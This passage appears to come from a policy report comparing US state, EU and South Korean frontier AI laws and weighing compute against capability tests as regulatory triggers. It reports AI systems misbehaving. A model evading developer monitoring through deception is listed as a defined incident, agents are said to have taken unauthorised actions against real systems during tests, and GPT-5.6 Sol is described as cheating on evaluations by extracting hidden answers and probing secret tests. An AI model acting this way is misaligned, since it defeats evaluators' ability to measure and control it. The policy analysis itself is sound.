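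Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report has to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

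The audit checks whether a company complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, but does not test the model. A company could write a framework with lax capability thresholds, follow it and receive a clean report. The audit would still reveal if a company never ran tests it had promised, which outsiders are unlikely to discover.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
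|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Compute alone switches on | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Same as California |
| Revenue adds | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
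| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who can seek civil penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the office for disclosure statements | Attorney General, and the agency for disclosure statements |
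| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the California date, and the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the split Illinois dates. The penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, New York's maximum for a repeat violation is 0.03 percent of revenue, a hundredth of the EU's 3 percent. Several violations could add up, but a large developer is more likely to worry about publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

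All three laws also allow for compliance through a federal standard. California and New York can recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that opts into that standard and meets it satisfies the state's reporting requirement. Illinois extends this to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

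Davis Wright Tremaine's article on Illinois argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to Tam, Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

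### Incidents and catastrophic risk

Compute and revenue are known in advance, but the state laws have another trigger that depends on events. A frontier developer of any size has to file a report after a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define as one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
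- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. An earlier draft of the bill set the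 threshold at more than 100 deaths.

The oversight condition has an odd result. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model for a ransomware campaign that causes $2 billion in damage. The campaign fits the definition if the model runs it alone, but apparently not if gang members direct the model and approve each step, even though the losses are the same and the model's help may have been just as important. The legislatures seem to have wanted to separate the dangers of autonomous AI from ordinary crime committed with software, but a capable model could make the ordinary crime much worse.

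Most of these incidents count only if physical harm or catastrophic damage occurs. Stealing a model's weights would not trigger a report by itself if nobody was hurt, whereas the European Commission treats serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents. California's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes theft leading to property damage, but only to determine which employees are protected.

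Events in 2026 show how much the definition can miss. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed in July that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A similar event at a company covered by SB 53 would be reportable only as deception, unless someone was injured or the damage was enormous. Breaking into an outsider's server does not in itself deceive the developer, so the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The paper also cites Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the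 threshold.

Deadlines differ in length and in when they start. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of a critical incident on 1 June and the company confirms it on 11 June. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due by 4 June. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company that treated confirmation as discovery would have until 26 June.

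Under the statutes, the incident leads only to a report. It does not move a company into the large tier, require new tests or pause a model's release. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the public sees only anonymised yearly summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A state agency alarmed by a report could pass it to other authorities, but the agency would need authority under another law to intervene.

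### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose total training compute reaches 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

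The decree adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and its risks must be capable of affecting life, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. Someone therefore has to judge whether a system above the compute threshold meets these conditions. This should exempt large but harmless systems, but it makes coverage less certain than a compute threshold alone would. Because the threshold is in a decree, the government can change it without asking the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology cannot change California's threshold that way.

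Enforcement is mild. The ministry can order an operator to correct a violation of Article 32, and an operator that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

The Korean trigger currently seems to reach only foreign companies, if any. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea, that host no developer of the most advanced models. To identify them, they applied SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations to published estimates of training compute up to 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fell below the threshold. A government with no such developer at home can set a compute trigger without burdening its own industry, but it has to enforce the duties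 against companies abroad.

Few of the twenty jurisdictions have laws that such a trigger could attach to. Sixteen address at least three of the survey's four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where crossing a threshold has little legal effect. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. They presumably do not count Korea's Article 32 because it requires operators to assess risks but does not specify an evaluation of the model.

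The survey is a working paper, and AI tools helped extract much of its data, so the exact percentages may change. But the researchers worked from the primary legal texts and asked outside experts to check their findings for each jurisdiction. They found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Regulators usually can't enforce a ban on conduct until someone breaks it.

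## How well does training compute work as a trigger?

The EU, South Korea and three US states use training compute to decide which models and companies are subject to extra duties. Compute is not dangerous in itself, so it is a useful trigger only if it picks out the models worth examining and keeps doing so as the technology changes.

### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) contains the fullest defence of compute as a trigger. It starts from scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities. A more able model is more useful to an attacker, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures would do more harm. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute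 is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

The practical advantages of compute are easier to defend. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it easily afterwards. A company that rents out chips could confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists similar advantages and adds that nobody can train a model without compute.

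Both papers propose a two-stage system. When a model crosses the threshold, the regulator learns that it exists and the developer must test it. The test results then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that without the first stage, a regulator relying on dangerous-capability tests alone would have to require them for every new model. This would require thousands of evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and start-ups would find the cost hardest to bear. The argument seems right, but it shows only that a law needs some inexpensive filter, not that compute is a good one.

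### The case against

Sara Hooker set out the best-known academic criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also objects that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that use them. Their reply answers critics who think compute is supposed to measure danger. It does less to answer Hooker's warning that thresholds may soon become obsolete, and they themselves want regulators to update the thresholds.

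In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with US banking rules that vary by how much capital a bank holds. He grants that the banking rules create incentive problems too, but companies generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost they want to cut. Commercial pressure therefore pushes models below the threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid the law, and the threshold adds another reason to economise. Ball's example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. The GPT-4 figure has to be an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published one, and parameters are only part of training compute, but the direction of the change is not in dispute.

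Heim and Koessler respond that at any given moment, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Better algorithms arrive gradually, and the developers of the largest models can use them too. Those developers evidently haven't just used them to make the same model with less compute, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown by about four times a year since 2010. So the pressure Ball describes allows more capable models to exist below the threshold, but there will still be models above it.

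Ball also thinks regulators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, he predicts it will eventually cover much of the industry. His objection to raising the threshold depends on large companies needing little supervision. In July 2026, two frontier developers disclosed unauthorised actions against real systems, which makes that harder to believe.

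### How many models cross the threshold

There is apparently no official EU list of models above the threshold, so the best count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, counting variants built on the same training run as one model. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Developers have released many large models since then, so the total must be higher now.

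Epoch AI rates nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it over the EU's threshold. Outsiders can tell roughly which companies are near the threshold but often cannot prove that one has crossed it.

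Two forecasts project that the number of models above compute thresholds will rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects the total stock of AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models each year, and how compute has been spread among them.

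| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30, or 10 to 80 in other scenarios |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235, or 61 to 528 in other scenarios |

Both forecasts count notable models, and both papers warn that the real totals could be higher. A regulator that can examine ten models a year closely could not do the same for 200.

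A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, though other scenarios give 3 and 56. But a developer could not tell whether the law applied without knowing how much compute its rivals were using, so a fixed threshold would be much easier to plan around.

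### How quickly a fixed threshold decays

While more models cross a fixed threshold, the capability that it originally marked moves below it. Suppose better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g every year. The capability that takes 10^25 operations today will, after t years, take

C(t) = 10^25 / g^t.

The right value of g is uncertain. Heim notes that only a few papers have measured algorithmic efficiency and that their estimates vary widely. The table uses factors of three and six to show how much the choice matters.

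| Years from now | Compute needed if g = 3 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, a developer could reach the original capability with about 3 to 11 percent of the threshold amount. After three years at the faster rate, it would need less than 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. A capability that first requires the American threshold of 10^26 operations would need less than the EU's 10^25 after about 2.1 years at g = 3, or 1.3 years at g = 6.

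The formula assumes that g is constant and that every developer has access to the best methods. Knowledge spreads with a delay, so a less expert company would need more compute than the table suggests. But post-training techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. They recommend accounting for these gains when setting thresholds.

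One proposed remedy is to count "effective compute", which multiplies a model's actual compute by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a reference model. If algorithms had become nine times as efficient, a run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would count as about 10^25. Heim advises against using this in law for now. Someone would have to choose the benchmark that defines efficiency, nobody could calculate the result until training was over, and companies would have to reveal how efficient their algorithms were.

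Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving the threshold either way, so the decay calculation alone does not show that it should fall. Lowering it as efficiency improves would keep the law focused on the same capability. But if experience shows that models at that level are fairly harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself, a regulator could reasonably raise it. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also let smaller organisations reach the threshold, which makes the duties more burdensome and supervision more expensive.

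Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on whether the law is meant to track the largest training runs or a fixed level of capability. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which matches the largest runs this year, and those runs grow fourfold a year. To keep tracking them, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year (g = 3), a threshold tracking the original capability would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144.

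The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising its compute threshold as those models improve. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which are just as serious when newer models are more capable, so the case for lowering its threshold is stronger. Lowering a threshold brings new companies under the law, and they will object, while raising it only releases companies. Increases are therefore probably easier to pass, whatever the evidence favours.

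### Compute that training totals leave out

OpenAI's releases since 2024 show that training compute can also misrank new models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model that many people found disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute. It estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so if both estimates are right, neither model would have met California's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26. However, the typical error in such an estimate is large enough that GPT-4.5 could fall on either side of that threshold.

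This is partly because developers found other ways to use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to a smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

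Running a model does not add to its training compute because the law counts the operations that change the model's weights, and the weights stay the same when the finished model answers a question. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. The Commission's training formula uses six because training also requires calculating corrections to the weights.

For a model with 400 billion parameters, like Firm A's in the earlier example, that is about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 operations. A user who has the model make 100 attempts at a hard problem, with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each, uses 8 × 10^18, or ten thousand times as much. This may produce a much better result, but the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

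In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model would fall at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier steps can also add ability, as can running dozens of small models together. Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all attach duties to training compute, and none attaches them to the compute used to run a model.

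Transformer suggests that a law could also count compute for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is fairly easy to include, and the EU's and New York's rules already count it. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. That argument is weakened by industry estimates, cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan, that post-training had grown to 10 to 20 percent of the total by 2025, with further growth expected.

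Counting the compute spent on users' questions would work badly. The 400-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 operations after producing 12.5 trillion tokens, so a popular service would cross the threshold through heavy use, even if each question was trivial. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee a related problem with models that keep learning after release, whose training would be hard to separate from their use. They also ask what should happen if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient architecture and its developer uses that architecture to build a successor below the threshold. The EU's guidelines answer several of their simpler questions, such as how to treat synthetic data, but not this one.

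Some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but accepts it because the technology changes so fast. The provision covers some capable models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but it loses the simplicity that made compute attractive, because someone has to judge what counts as similar.

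### Who can change the number

Because compute thresholds become outdated, the procedure for revising them matters almost as much as the starting figure. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments. Either can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or within six if the period is extended. The Commission can therefore change the number in months without reopening the Act. As of September 2026, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

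California's procedure is slower, because only the legislature can act on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by then. If the governor signed an amendment in autumn 2027 and it followed SB 53's timetable, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, two years after the original. By then a developer could reach the capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 with 1.1 × 10^25 if the compute required fell threefold each year (g = 3), or 2.8 × 10^24 if it fell sixfold (g = 6).

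Leaving the decision to the legislature has some merit, because extending a law to new companies is a political choice and elected members are accountable for it. But a legislature can ignore a recommendation without giving reasons. The EU gives the decision to the body that supervises the models, which knows more about them but also has an interest in how many it has to supervise. Neither law includes a formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

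### Triggering duties on the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They believe companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often and would find it easier to understand.

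They also argue that many risks are not tied to a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Duties attached to the company could cover all of these risks and would avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer would regularly report any major new capabilities in whatever it was building.

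Research spending is a better measure than the revenue threshold in California's law, at least for this purpose. Suppose Firm C has revenue of $450 million and spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research. It would stay in California's lower tier but fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. The proposal would also exclude a large retailer that was only experimenting with AI, which addresses one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections to size thresholds.

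Research spending also includes work that training totals leave out. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of the rest pays for experiments, and the EU's count excludes those whose results the developer discards. A company could spend far more than $1 billion in a year without training a single model above 10^26 operations.

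The accounting would be complicated. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so a company could dispute which projects count. Outsiders also cannot see planned spending. A company might divide its research among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognise such schemes, because banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control and there are few frontier developers to watch.

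The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that the trigger would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. That could matter within two or three years, because the decay calculation implies that a capability only the largest developers can afford today may by then cost a small fraction as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They think strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. The only measure they firmly support for that situation is heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

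## Can measured capability be the trigger?

A law could base its trigger on what a model can do in tests. It would cover a dangerous model that a small company trained cheaply and exempt a large but harmless one. But a test result depends heavily on how the tester runs the test, so the statute has to regulate the test as well as the model.

### What a statute would have to fix

A statute could add duties once a model's "time horizon" reached 40 hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed this measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the length of task that the model can complete half the time. To use this as a trigger, the statute would have to specify the task, the procedure, how much effort testers must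 make to draw out the model's best performance, the pass mark and the allowance for error.

METR's tasks are software work, so this trigger would use programming skill as a stand-in for danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object even to using tests of dangerous skills as the main trigger, because such tests do not address failures that nobody has foreseen. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and they would keep compute as the trigger, using broad capability tests to recalibrate it. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel could lower the threshold. That would replace the guessed efficiency factor in the decay calculation above with a measured one, but the threshold would still miss any model that gained its abilities after training.

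The test procedure covers the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the wording of the instructions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a prompt that preserved its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, and even an experienced developer can do too little of it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company does, so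 it calls for conservative tests. A statute could at least require the tester to use tools as good as those the developer gives its customers.

Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent will score between 40 and 60 on a test of 100 independent tasks about 95 percent of the time. If the threshold is 55, the statute must specify whether a score of 52 triggers the duties. It could use the score itself, the upper end of the margin of error, which is cautious, or the lower end, which favours the developer.

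The allowance may also have to cover progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer for sixfold scaling, but the company later conceded that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model reaches one but still seems far from danger, the company may move the threshold.

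Levy and Perl suggest separating the value judgement from the engineering. An authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and a statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's failure rate. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Lower limits require much more testing. If a system has no failures in n random trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 300 trials without a failure.

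The method, whose worked example is an automatic braking system, covers a system's own errors but not deliberate attacks. Someone seeking help with a weapon will keep trying prompts until one works, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of misuse risk. The method's division of labour would still be useful in a law on frontier models, because the company's engineers would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable.

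### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

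METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The last three columns of the table apply the imagined 40-hour trigger to each result.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Triggered by the estimate? | Triggered by the upper end? | Triggered by the lower end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
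| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes, just | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not published | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

So the same test runs could leave OpenAI with no extra duties or with all of them, depending on two drafting choices that a legislature could easily overlook. The interval in the second row is wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

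METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A statute could allow this kind of judgement, but the trigger would no longer be automatic.

How to score cheating depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to know whether a model can do a week of software work, cheating should count as a failure. If they are worried about cyberattacks, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown a relevant skill, which a failing score would hide. But a passing score would credit the model with software work it didn't do, so it would make more sense to measure such exploits separately.

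Capability measurements are imprecise even when no one disputes the scoring. METR earlier estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, whereas the EU expects compute estimates to be accurate within 30 percent. METR's tasks also take people a day at most, so any result near 40 hours is an extrapolation. A legislature that wanted a real measurement for a 40-hour trigger would first have to pay someone to build longer tasks.

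### Two scores on one day

A model's test result can depend as much on the harness, the software that presents the test and carries out the model's moves, as on the scoring. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI benchmarks, tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, it reported best scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's score also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed.

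| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 50 percent, Astra would trigger the duties at the three highest settings of the Standard harness but not at the three lowest. With a pass mark of 80 percent, it would trigger them at every setting of the other harness but at no setting of the Standard harness. Requiring testers to spend a minimum amount would not solve the problem, since the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 or so spent on the run that scored 62.7 percent.

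OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it. A developer has much less reason to look for better settings when a higher score would bring new duties.

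ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare all models on the same terms, and its Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A trigger meant to address danger should use something closer to the Provider Adapter, because customers get those features too. The law would then have to require a new test when the developer improves its tools, even if the model's weights stay the same.

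Scores also mislead when they are reported without their test conditions. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how reports, including an earlier one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The scores were for puzzle games with fixed rules, which don't test dangerous skills. The gap between harnesses might be much smaller on a biology exam, so a regulator would need to measure the gap for each test.

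### Choosing the pass mark

A capability trigger can fail in two ways. It can fire on a safe model, which imposes needless costs, or miss a dangerous one. Lowering the pass mark reduces the second error and increases the first, so the best mark depends on how costly each error is. The expected cost per model is

E = d × M × C_miss + (1 − d) × F × C_false

where d is the share of tested models that are dangerous, M is the probability of missing a dangerous model, F is the probability of firing on a safe one, and C_miss and C_false are the costs of each error. The best pass mark makes E as small as possible. For a single model, the rule is to fire when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

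In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 70, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as flagging a safe one.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Safe models caught, out of 90 | Total cost, counting a false alarm as 1 |
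|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 252 |
| 55 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 94 |
| 42 | 0.3 | 40.2 | 56 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 75.7 | 76 |

Losses are lowest with a threshold of about 42, even though four-fifths of the models it catches are safe. Losses are much higher with a threshold of 55, the halfway mark, because it misses more of the dangerous models.

This low mark makes sense only if the duty is fairly light, such as further testing. Suppose crossing it halted the model's release, so that a false alarm did ten times as much harm while a miss did the same harm as before. The best mark would then rise to about 59. A law with light and heavy duties should therefore set a different mark for each.

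The testing procedure matters here too. Astra's two scores were 37 points apart. If a weaker harness lowered every score by just 20 points, a pass mark of 42 would work like one of 62. The regulator would miss about three of the ten dangerous models, and the total cost would rise from 56 to 155.

Nobody knows the real value of d or of the costs, so the formula cannot give a legislature a reliable number, but it does show how strong the evidence needs to be. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the trigger should fire once the probability of danger passes about 2 percent, long before there is proof.

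Developers already use something like this low standard of proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard if missing a critical capability would be very harmful, but an outsider can't tell whether it means a probability of 2 percent or 20 percent.

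### Thresholds that developers write

Current laws mostly avoid these problems by letting developers set their own capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks.

SB 53 gives these thresholds legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether they do, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's audits will partly fill this gap from 2028, but only under Illinois law.

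The EU's Code of Practice works in a similar way. In METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, a hypothetical developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. A company that signs the code and then ignores its own framework would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55, and could presumably face a fine.

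The three best-known frameworks define their thresholds differently. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR still cited in June 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them. A higher threshold applies if it can replace scarce world-leading specialists | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant harm |
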